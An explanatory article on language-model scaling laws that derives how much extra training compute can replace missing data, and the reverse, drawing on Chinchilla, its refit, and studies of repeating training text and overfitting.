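# How much compute can replace data in training AI models, and how much data can replace compute

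## Loss, data and compute, and what an exchange rate between them means

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers make one by running an enormous amount of writing through it and repeatedly adjusting it so that its predictions improve. The writing is called data, and the arithmetic that computers perform on it is called compute. Researchers who have trained many models of different sizes find that the accuracy of the predictions depends on data and compute in a regular way, which they describe with formulas called scaling laws. Developers use these formulas mainly to decide how large a model to build on a given budget. They can also use them to calculate a kind of exchange rate, which is how much more compute it would take to get an equally good model from less data, or how much more data would make up for a shortage of compute.

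### Training and loss

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of "highest", which a tokenizer may cut into "high" and "est". The model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that multiply whatever passes through them. Their count, N, runs from millions to more than a trillion, and they start out random. In the forward pass, the model takes in a passage and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. In the backward pass, the training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next, works out which small change to each parameter would have made that token more probable, and makes the changes. Developers call this stage pretraining. They then train the model further on instructions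 and on problems with checkable answers, but the best-known scaling laws describe pretraining.

Loss measures a model's prediction error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, one hundredth gives 4.61, and complete certainty in the right token would give zero. Researchers average this over a large body of text held out of the training data. An average loss of 2.30 represents about as much uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. No model can bring the loss down to zero, because what a writer will put next is not always predictable. Losses are comparable only between models with the same tokenizer and the same test text, since a tokenizer that cuts words into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to predict.

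### Counting tokens and operations

"The amount of data" can mean two things. One is the number of distinct tokens in the collection, the unique tokens U. The other is the number of tokens that the model processes in training, D, which counts a token again each time it comes round. One full pass over the collection is an epoch, so D equals U times the number of epochs. The gap can be wide. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the study from which much of this research descends, had about 22 billion tokens of training text, taken from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. Their standard run took 250,000 steps, with 512 passages of 1,024 tokens at each step. That makes 131 billion tokens, so a model with access to the whole collection went through it almost six times. (They use the letter D for the size of the collection.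 The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues uses it for tokens processed, repeats included, and this has become a common convention.)

Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It is a count and not a speed: a slow machine needs longer than a fast one but performs the same C. For a standard language model there is a handy approximation,

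C ≈ 6 × N × D,

and the 6 is easy to account for. On the forward pass each token meets each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, 4 operations, because at every layer of the model the program has to calculate how the error depends on that layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can carry the correction back to the layer before.

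The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also offer the formula to developers who must estimate their training compute under the EU's AI Act. An annex gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which training compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

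The approximation 6ND leaves out the operations that relate each token to earlier ones in the same passage. According to Kaplan and colleagues' operation counts, the ratio of omitted to counted operations is the length of the passage divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token). With passages of 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, that is 5%. With passages of 100,000 tokens and a width of 10,000, it would be 83%, and 6ND would be a serious underestimate. The Commission's footnote compares the passage length with the number of parameters instead of the width, a test that practically any model passes. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token. For these, N has to mean the active parameters, as it does in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), which also replaces the 6 with a constant κ that depends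 on how one counts operations.

### Power laws

In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues found that when data and training time were plentiful, loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, with each doubling of parameters multiplying the loss by 0.95. (In symbols, the loss is proportional to N^−0.076, and 2^−0.076 is 0.95.) So if a model has a loss of 3.00, a model twice as large will have a loss of 2.85, one four times as large 2.70, and one eight times as large 2.56. Each further reduction of about 5% requires doubling the model again, so halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times as large.

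Loss follows the same pattern as data grows, with a slightly larger exponent of 0.095, when the model is large enough. The evidence for this was weaker, because the data trend held over little more than two orders of magnitude, compared with six for parameters. A pure power law also can't be completely right, because it implies that loss would keep falling toward zero. Later formulas add a minimum loss to account for the part of text that nobody could predict.

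These laws also describe one input at a time, with the other in ample supply. If one is held fixed while the other grows, the gains fade. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that a model with few parameters cannot represent all the patterns in language, and that a very large model remains mediocre if it has seen too little text. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, a model eight times as large needed roughly five times as much data to keep a shortage of data from hurting its performance.

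### Equal-loss curves and the exchange rate

An equal-loss curve shows every combination of data and compute that gives the same loss. Economists use the same kind of curve, called an isoquant, for inputs that can partly replace each other in producing a fixed output. For example, a farmer might be able to grow 100 tonnes of grain on 40 hectares with 400 hours of work, or on 20 hectares with 1,200 hours of more careful work (the figures are invented). Both combinations of land and labour lie on the isoquant for 100 tonnes.

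Moving along the curve gives the exchange rate, which is the factor by which one input must grow to make up for a cut in the other. For the farmer, halving the land takes three times the labour, so the rate for that halving is 3. For a model, let C(U) be the least compute that reaches a chosen loss from U unique tokens. If the data shrinks by a factor k, the exchange rate is C(U/k) divided by C(U). The rate depends on the chosen loss, the starting point and the size of the cut, so a figure given without them means little. For example, if the farmer halves the land again, to 10 hectares, it may be impossible to keep up the harvest with any amount of labour, because a hectare catches only so much sunlight.

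How the exchange rate behaves depends on the inputs. Rainwater and well water are perfect substitutes. A litre of one always replaces a litre of the other, so the curve is a straight line from axis to axis. Tractors and drivers are needed in fixed proportion. A second tractor is no use to a lone driver, so neither input can replace the other and the curve is L-shaped. Land and labour are in between. Each can replace some of the other, at a worsening rate, until a minimum is reached. Below a certain area, the land can't produce the harvest however hard people work on it, and below a certain number of hours, nobody could sow and reap it however much land there was. For a language model, the corresponding quantities are the data minimum and the compute minimum for a given loss.

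In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) treat a scaling law as an economist would treat the output of a factory, with model size and training tokens as the inputs. They calculate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another and ranges from zero for inputs needed in fixed proportions to infinity for perfect substitutes. For the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to more than 400 models in 2022, they get about 0.76, so model size and tokens are partial substitutes, like land and labour.

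The figure is partly a result of the type of formula the researchers chose to fit. In a Chinchilla-type formula, the loss above the floor is the sum of two shortfalls, one from having too few parameters and one from having too few tokens. Suppose the target allows a total shortfall of 0.4. If the shortage of tokens accounts for 0.3, the model must be large enough to keep its own share down to 0.1; if the tokens account for the full 0.4, no finite model can reach the target. Each input therefore has a minimum, and when both terms shrink with the same exponent α, the elasticity is 1/(1 + α), which is below 1 for any positive α. These minimums follow from the formula, and only further experiments can settle whether real models run into them far outside the range tested.

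Hao and Merrill then simplify the law to fixed proportions, like tractors and drivers. That may be reasonable for their calculation of profits, but it can't be used to measure an exchange rate, because it assumes there isn't one.

### Why data and compute are not independent

A developer can choose model size and the number of training tokens separately, but compute depends on both (C ≈ 6ND), so training a given model on more tokens takes more compute. With 6 × 10²² FLOP, a developer can train a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens or a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion. In the second case, having the other 9 trillion tokens makes no difference, because no compute is left to process them.

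This means that as a developer uses more fresh tokens to reach a fixed loss, the training compute first falls and then rises. At first the model can shrink faster than the token count grows, so the product N × D falls and the extra data saves compute. But the model cannot shrink below a certain size without missing the target loss, and as it nears that size, each further token increases the compute needed. The lowest point of the curve is the compute-optimal split, and past it, additional data no longer replaces compute. Developers go past it on purpose because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, according to van Duijn and colleagues, which is far more than would minimize training compute for its loss.

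On the other side of that point, where text is scarce, extra compute in the formula can go into either a larger N or more epochs over the same U. A larger N helps because larger models learn more from each token, and Kaplan and colleagues found that they reached a given loss with fewer tokens than smaller models needed. The exchange rate also depends heavily on how much each additional pass over the same text lowers the loss.

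### Exchange rate and price

The exchange rate is the number of operations that can replace a given number of tokens at the same loss, regardless of what either costs. A developer who wants to spend as little as possible moves along the equal-loss curve to the point where the last dollar spent on data saves exactly one dollar of compute. That point depends on prices, so cheaper chips will change the developer's choice but not the curve.

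The price of data is especially unsettled. Hao and Merrill set it at zero, which is close to what developers have paid for most of the text they take from the web. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 models from scratch, at 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour. It was generally 10 to 1,000 times the cost of the training run, and about 6,000 times for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They meant these estimates to be low. At the same rates, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have cost $85,560 to write, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million. A replacement cost is not a market price, but a court ruling on copyright could still move the price of data far from zero without changing how much data a model needs to reach a given loss.

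The physical rate is the one that matters for limits on AI. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that regulators increasingly use training compute to identify models of potential concern. A threshold attaches duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, while a cap would forbid those models. But a cap on one input may not limit what developers achieve if they can replace it with another. How much they can replace depends on the exchange rate and on whether the minimum is real.

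## The exchange rate implied by compute-optimal scaling laws

The best-known scaling law for language models gives a first estimate of both the rate and the minimum. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, developed it to find how large a model should be, and how many tokens it should train on, for a fixed amount of compute. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training tokens.

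### The Chinchilla law

In one method, Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size four times, with run lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size and the best number of tokens both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute, so a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model 10 times as large on 10 times as many tokens.

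They also trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At a given budget, a larger model trains on fewer tokens, so loss falls as size increases until the model has too little training text, and then rises. The optimum scaled with compute in nearly the same way, with model size growing as C^0.49 and tokens as C^0.51.

The remaining method was to fit one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

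L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the minimum loss, and the other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too few tokens. The exponents α and β determine how fast each term shrinks as parameters and tokens increase. In this fit, the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.46 and the optimal number of tokens as compute to the power 0.54, which is a little further from an even split than the other estimates.

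Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27, so 100 times the compute called for just 3.5 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers lower it over the course of a run, which improves the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took losses from partway through, before the rate had come down, so these losses were higher than short runs with their own schedules would have reached. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes. Later studies, summarized in *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), traced more of the disagreement to how the two groups had counted parameters and operations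 and tuned their training.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their answer on a large model. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of a large test collection and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. This is good evidence that Gopher had too little data for its size, but it compares only two runs, and the team had no tests at intermediate scales.

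### Corrections to the fit

The published formula turned out to be a poor fit to its own data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original losses, so they recovered them from a figure in which the position of each dot shows a run's model size and compute, and its colour shows the loss. They obtained 245 runs, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again:

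L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original formula had exponents of 0.3392 for model size and 0.2849 for data. It differs from the refitted formula mainly in the data exponent. The original values give an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 20, in line with their other two methods. The refitted formula gives an optimum of about 20.

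The cause was a mistake in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The average was so small that the program stopped before it found the best values. Hoffmann's group confirmed this. The same mistake made the results look far too precise. The published range for the growth exponent of model size was 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs.

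More recent work supports the correction. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) decodes 115 runs from a figure and estimates a growth exponent of about 0.50, with an uncertainty range more than forty times as wide as the published one. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits a formula that treats a model's width and depth separately and finds a data exponent of 0.34 ± 0.01. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tests how much the original results change when the analysis is perturbed, and confirms the advice on splitting a budget. All three papers reanalyse the same experiments, so they show that the refit describes those runs well, but not that other models would behave the same way.

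### Deriving the exchange rate

Hoffmann and colleagues used their loss formula to find the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. A few more lines of algebra turn the same formula into an exchange rate between compute and data.

Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with compute C and D tokens can train a model with N = C/(6D) parameters. Putting this into the formula gives

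L = E + A × (6D/C)^α + B/D^β

Data now appears in both the middle and last terms. For a fixed amount of compute, training on more tokens shrinks the last term but requires a smaller model, which makes the middle term larger. These effects cancel at the compute-optimal split, where α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. At that split, limited data therefore accounts for α/(α+β) of the loss above E, or 49% with the refitted exponents, and limited model size accounts for the other 51%.

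Let N*, D* and C* be the parameters, tokens and compute of the compute-optimal run for some target loss. Suppose the developer has only D*/k tokens, where k > 1.

1. The shortfall from data grows by a factor of k^β.
2. To keep the loss the same, the shortfall from model size must shrink to [(α+β) − αk^β]/β of its former value.
3. To shrink it by that much, the model must grow by a factor equal to that fraction raised to the power −1/α.
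4. Compute is proportional to model size times tokens, and there are now k times fewer tokens.

The exchange rate is therefore

C/C* = (1/k) × [((α+β) − αk^β)/β]^(−1/α)

If the total shortfall is 100, halving the data (k = 2) raises the part due to data from 49 to 63. To keep the total at 100, the part due to model size has to fall from 51 to 37, which takes a model about 2.5 times as large. The larger model processes half as many tokens, so compute rises by a factor of about 1.26.

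The table gives the results for other amounts of data, all relative to the compute-optimal run. They are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| Fresh tokens | Parameters | Compute, refitted exponents | Compute, first published exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.40 | 1.59 | 1.52 |
| 2 times | 0.57 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| Optimal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| 1/3 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
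| 1/4 | 17 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| 1/5 | 62 | 12 | 6.5 |
| 1/6 | 450 | 75 | 17 |
| 1/7 | 240,000 | 35,000 | 78 |

When k reaches ((α+β)/α)^(1/β), the expression in square brackets falls to zero and the required compute becomes infinite. This happens at k = 7.1 with the refitted exponents and at k = 8.5 with those first published. According to the law, a model therefore can't reach the target loss with less than about a seventh of the compute-optimal data (the data minimum), however much compute it uses.

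The formula no longer contains the constants A, B and E or the target loss, so the same multiples apply to weak and strong models, as long as the starting point is the compute-optimal run for the target loss. The absolute amounts do depend on the target. Halving the loss above E takes 6.7 times as many tokens and a model 7.3 times as large, and therefore 49 times the compute. The minimum amount of data also rises by a factor of 6.7.

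Chinchilla is a useful baseline because the refitted law puts the best split of its compute at 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind chose. Reaching the same loss with 700 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion would take about 176 billion parameters and 26% more compute. With 350 billion tokens it would take 1.2 trillion parameters and 4.3 times the compute, and with 233 billion tokens it would take 31 trillion parameters. Below about 196 billion tokens, no model of any size could reach that loss.

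DeepMind's Gopher is well inside this range. By the refitted law, the compute-optimal way to match its loss would have been to train a model with 47 billion parameters on 890 billion tokens. That would have taken about half the compute and three times the data that DeepMind used.

### Why the first cuts are cheap and the last ones are not

Near the optimum, compute can replace data at almost no cost. With 10% less data, the developer needs only 0.4% more compute. The reason is that the optimum is the bottom of a valley, where the curve is level. The larger model costs more per token, but there are fewer tokens to process, and for a small change the two almost cancel. For values of k close to 1, the formula reduces to

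ln(C/C*) ≈ ½ (α+β) (ln k)²

so that the extra cost depends on the square of the cut, measured in logarithms. That makes a small cut very cheap.

Further cuts in data then take increasingly more compute to offset. Losing another 1% of the tokens raises the compute by 0.8% at half the optimal data, 3.5% at a quarter, and about 15% at a sixth. At a sixth, the shortage of data accounts for 94% of the total shortfall that the target allows. The model's limited size can account for only the remaining 6%, down from 51%. Because that part of the shortfall shrinks slowly as the model grows, this takes a model about 450 times as large.

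Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in success rates on mathematics problems rather than in loss. They fitted a formula of the same type to eight models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and calculated how much performance a developer loses by choosing the wrong model size for a compute budget. Choosing a slightly wrong size barely reduces performance, but a model that is far too large or far too small wastes so much compute that it does no better than a well-planned run with a tiny fraction of the budget. Their models all came from one family, and the way performance falls as the error in model size grows follows from the formula they chose.

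The lower rows of the table also go beyond what Hoffmann and colleagues tested. A compute-optimal model has about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio falls to 4 with half the data, 1 with a third, and 0.3 with a quarter. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded as outliers all had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The formula predicted them badly, and their losses were much higher than those of other runs with similar compute. So the formula, which adds two separate terms, may be too optimistic when data is very scarce.

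### How much the answer depends on the fit

The figure for half the data is fairly secure. It stays between 1.24 and 1.28 if both exponents are higher or lower by 0.02, their standard error. With the same changes, the figure for a sixth of the data ranges from 28 to about 570. Even rounding the exponents to two decimal places changes it from 75 to 91.

Different training runs give more varied results. Hao and Merrill list exponents that Merrill and a larger group fitted to three other families of language models in 2026, and all of them are lower than Chinchilla's. Videau and colleagues, at Meta, changed the formula as well. They raise the sum of the two shortfalls to a power q:

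L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^q

They raised the sum to a power because the plain sum predicts loss poorly for models trained on far too little or far too much data for their size. The power does not affect which combinations of N and D have equal losses, so the exchange-rate formula still holds with the exponents they fitted. They fitted the new law to their own grid of runs and to part of Farseer, a public grid of 404 runs, and kept the rest of Farseer for testing.

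| Fit | α | β | Compute for half the data | Data minimum (share of optimal data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, first published | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.21 | 12% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.26 | 14% |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 1.25 | 13% |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 1.98 | 37% |
| Merrill's group, first family | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.14 | 5% |
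| Merrill's group, second family | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.14 | 5% |
| Merrill's group, third family | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3% |

In six of the seven fits, halving the data requires between 12% and 26% more compute. In the seventh, which uses the new formula on Meta's own grid, it requires twice as much. Most of the difference comes from the choice of formula, since a plain sum fitted to the same runs gives an increase of 23% and a data minimum of 12%. The new formula predicted held-out runs on that grid much better than the plain sum did, which is a reason to take the higher figure seriously. On the original Chinchilla measurements the two formulas were about equally accurate, so that comparison gives no reason to discard Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of those measurements.

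The data minimum varies from 3% to 37%, and no single value deserves much weight, because the minimum describes an infinitely large model and has to be extrapolated from finite ones. Videau and colleagues point out a related problem. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so a high floor fits the runs as well as a low floor that the loss approaches more slowly. These two possibilities differ most at the extremes.

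The best split between model size and data also depends on the training text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which finds systematic biases in the method of fitting valleys, lists DeepSeek's growth exponents for model size as 0.45, 0.52 and 0.58 on three collections of text. DeepSeek's explanation, which Besiroglu and colleagues mention, is that better text favours a larger model with fewer tokens per parameter.

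### More data than the optimum

The formula also works in the other direction, with k below 1. If a developer trains on four times the optimal number of tokens, the model can be 40% of the optimal size and still reach the same loss. But training compute rises by 59%, because four times the tokens pass through a model that is only 2.5 times smaller. Adding more data shrinks the model less and less. Even with unlimited tokens, the model could not be smaller than about 15% of the optimal size.

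Training past the optimum, as Meta did with Llama 3, is called over-training. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a model 40% as large as the compute-optimal one uses 60% less compute for each token it produces. This saving offsets the extra training compute once the model has produced about 2.9 times as many tokens as the compute-optimal run would have trained on. To match Chinchilla's loss, such a model would have 28 billion parameters, train on 5.6 trillion tokens and break even after producing around 4 trillion. A developer with many users may pass that point easily, but a research group that trains a model for a few experiments will not.

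Over-training therefore lowers the cost of running a model but doesn't reduce training compute. A developer who has four times the optimal data and wants to minimize training compute would leave three quarters of it unused. C* is thus the least compute that can reach the target loss. Increasing the data from a quarter of the optimal amount to the full amount saves 77% of the compute, but no further increase, even a hundredfold one, saves any more.

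### Elasticity, and a formula to avoid

With the refitted exponents, the elasticity of substitution between model size and tokens is between 0.73 and 0.74, slightly below the 0.76 that Hao and Merrill calculated from the original exponents. This means that if a developer moves along an equal-loss curve until one extra parameter replaces 10% more tokens than before, the ratio of tokens to parameters rises by about 7.4%. Hao and Merrill call the two inputs complements because the elasticity is below 1, though each can still partly replace the other.

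This elasticity relates parameters to tokens and should not be applied to compute and tokens. The elasticity between compute and data, derived from the same law, changes along the curve. It is zero at the compute-optimal point, 0.44 at half the data and 0.64 at a quarter, and it approaches 0.74 near the data minimum. The value is zero at the optimum even though the first cuts in data require almost no extra compute. This is because elasticity reflects the proportional change in the extra compute needed per token removed, not its level. That amount starts at zero, so any increase is infinitely large in proportion.

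Some economic models skip these complications by giving compute and data separate terms. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), for example, writes the loss as E + A/C^φ + B/D^φ and sets the elasticity between compute and data at a constant 0.83. The paper uses this formula because it includes a data minimum: with fixed data, no amount of compute brings the loss down to E. But C already depends on D. In the formula, if compute is fixed, more data always lowers the loss, whereas in the Chinchilla law the loss falls until the compute-optimal point and then rises. The formula also implies that a developer could keep cutting training compute by collecting more data, long after that stops working. The error may matter little in a model of competition between AI companies, but it gives the wrong exchange rate between compute and data.

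Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) write in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that the elasticities between data and other inputs "remain empirically undetermined". They are referring to AI production as a whole, where the elasticities may differ between tasks and companies can generate synthetic data. The Chinchilla law covers a much narrower case, the loss on ordinary text when no token is repeated in training.

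### Learning problems in which more data saves time

Learning theory provides an objection to the claim that data beyond the optimum saves no training compute, because in some problems a program finishes sooner when it has more examples. In *SVM Optimization* (2008), Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro showed this for support vector machines, an older method of sorting examples into two classes. They argued that the time to reach a given accuracy on new examples should fall as the training set grows, contrary to the usual assumption that a larger set takes longer to process, and they observed this decrease in experiments with a simple training method.

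Shalev-Shwartz (2008), in *SVM from ML Perspective*, explains why more data can shorten training by dividing the error into three parts. The first comes from restricting the program to simple rules. The second comes from having only a sample of examples, and is inversely proportional to the sample's size. The third comes from stopping before the program has found the best rule for that sample. In an invented example, the target allows a total error of 10 points and the restriction accounts for 4. With a small sample, the second part might be 5, which leaves 1 point for stopping early, so the program has to run for a long time. With a sample five times as large, the second part is only 1, and the program can stop when it is still 5 points away from the best rule.

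*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) describes a similar trade-off in neural networks, based on about 200,000 training runs on an artificial puzzle. The network is given a string of zeros and ones and must learn, from examples alone, to tell whether a few particular positions contain an odd or even number of ones. When there were barely enough examples to solve the puzzle, training took many more steps. Wider networks needed fewer examples, even though they had more parameters for memorizing them.

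These results fit the part of the equal-loss curve where data is scarce. There the Chinchilla law also implies that more data saves compute, and the benefit of wider networks corresponds to using a larger model to make up for missing tokens. The saving has a limit in Shalev-Shwartz's division of the error. The part from the limited sample cannot fall below zero, so the error allowed from stopping early reaches a maximum and the running time stops improving. A language model that trains on fresh tokens at every step is already at that limit, so adding text it never uses cannot speed up its training.

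The networks in the puzzle experiments trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, so the additional compute went into repetition, which the Chinchilla law leaves out. Hoffmann and colleagues trained all their models for less than one epoch, and in their law only a larger model can make up for missing data.

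## What a repeated token is worth

The simplest way to use more compute in place of data is to train on the same text more than once. A second pass takes as much compute as training on an equal amount of new text, so its value depends on how much the model still learns from text it has already seen.

### Effective data

Most later work on this question builds on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025; first version 2023). They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to almost 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens of web text. In one set of experiments they fixed the compute and varied only the number of distinct tokens, so that a run with a quarter of the text went through it four times (four epochs). Up to four epochs, the loss and the scores on language tasks were almost the same as with fresh text. Further epochs helped less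 and less, and by about the 40th they added practically nothing.

To build this into a scaling law, Muennighoff's group replaced the number of training tokens with effective data, D′, the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect. They assumed that each pass loses a constant fraction of the value of the pass before. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), which uses the law to compare two kinds of language model, writes this as a geometric sum. If the fraction lost is δ, then R passes over U unique tokens are worth U × [1 − (1 − δ)^R]/δ fresh tokens. However large R becomes, the total never exceeds U/δ. Muennighoff and colleagues use a smooth approximation:

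D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* fitted the constant R* to 182 training runs and got about 15.4. With that value, two epochs count as 1.97 epochs of fresh text, four as 3.7, eight as 6.6 and sixteen as 10.6. The fortieth epoch adds about 8% of a fresh one. The total approaches a limit of 1 + R* fresh epochs, so repeating a text can't make it worth more than about 16 times its length.

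If this is right, data is much easier to replace than the Chinchilla law alone suggests. If a developer with half the compute-optimal data goes through it twice, the effective data comes to 98% of the optimum, and a model 2% larger closes the gap, at a cost of 2% more compute instead of 26%. With a quarter of the data and four epochs, the developer needs about 8% more compute instead of 4.3 times as much. With an eighth of the data and eight epochs the increase is about 22%, whereas without repetition the target is out of reach. The data minimum falls from about a seventh of the optimal amount to less than a hundredth. (These figures combine the exponents of Besiroglu and colleagues with Muennighoff's constant. They leave out a similar discount that Muennighoff's law applies to parameters beyond what the unique text calls for.)

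The largest gains required far more compute. With 100 million unique tokens, the compute-optimal model for a single epoch has about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues more than halved its loss by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs, which took around 7,000 times the compute.

### Repeats that do harm

A year before the first version of that study, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic reported much worse results from repeating data in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 90% were fresh and 10% came from a small sample that the model saw many times. A model with 800 million parameters that saw 0.1% of the data 100 times performed only about as well as one with 340 to 400 million.

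The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, roughly where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero, meaning it had memorized the text. Repeating a larger sample a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny one very many times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in the damaging range, the sample is small enough to memorize but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity.

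The repeated tokens in this experiment hurt the model more than leaving them out would have. By the refitted Chinchilla law, removing a tenth of 100 billion tokens would hurt an 800-million-parameter model about as much as making it 6% smaller, but the repeats hurt it as much as shrinking it by at least half. An effective-data formula can't represent this harm, because the lowest value it can give a repeated token is zero.

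Repeated data harmed some abilities more than the average loss shows. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving the models one paragraph eleven times in a row. When repeated data made up 3% of the training data and was repeated the most damaging number of times, models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size, although their overall loss matched that of models at most 15% smaller. The parts of the network that continue a pattern by looking up its earlier occurrence had also deteriorated.

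Muennighoff and colleagues also saw signs of harm. Several of their models got worse at around 200 epochs and then improved again. They left most of these runs out of the fit because their formula can describe performance leveling off but not getting worse. They expected that with better training settings, performance would level off instead.

### An overfitting penalty

A model overfits when it learns the particular passages in its training text at the expense of predicting new ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace and colleagues at Cornell University add a term for this to the Chinchilla formula. They count every repeated token as if it were fresh, and charge for the repetition separately:

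L = E + A/N^α + B/(R × U)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and the size of the model, and shrinks as the unique text grows. The constant P measures how strongly a given way of training overfits. In a more flexible version with four constants, the penalty grows as the number of extra epochs to the power 1.68, so each further epoch adds more to the penalty than the one before.

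The group tested the formula on a grid of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. The version with one constant accounts for 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, and the version with four constants accounts for 99%. Muennighoff's effective-data formula, fitted to the same runs, accounts for 58%. The additive penalty also fitted Muennighoff's runs better, including some with up to 64 epochs.

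Under the group's constants, a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens has 1.41 added to its loss by the shortage of data after one epoch. After eight epochs the shortage adds only 0.58 and the penalty for repetition adds 0.13, so repetition has lowered the loss a great deal. Training for sixteen epochs would cut the loss from the shortage by another 0.15 but raise the penalty by 0.35, so this model can benefit from about eight epochs at most.

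Lovelace and colleagues then tested three scaling laws against each other. They used each law to choose a model size and a number of epochs for a fixed amount of unique text and compute, and trained all the chosen models. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Chinchilla law, which treats repeated tokens as fresh, gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs. Muennighoff's law gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, and the new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The resulting perplexities were 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) The new law's choice also did best at the two smaller budgets they tried, and on an average of 19 language tasks. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the runs were not used to estimate the constants.

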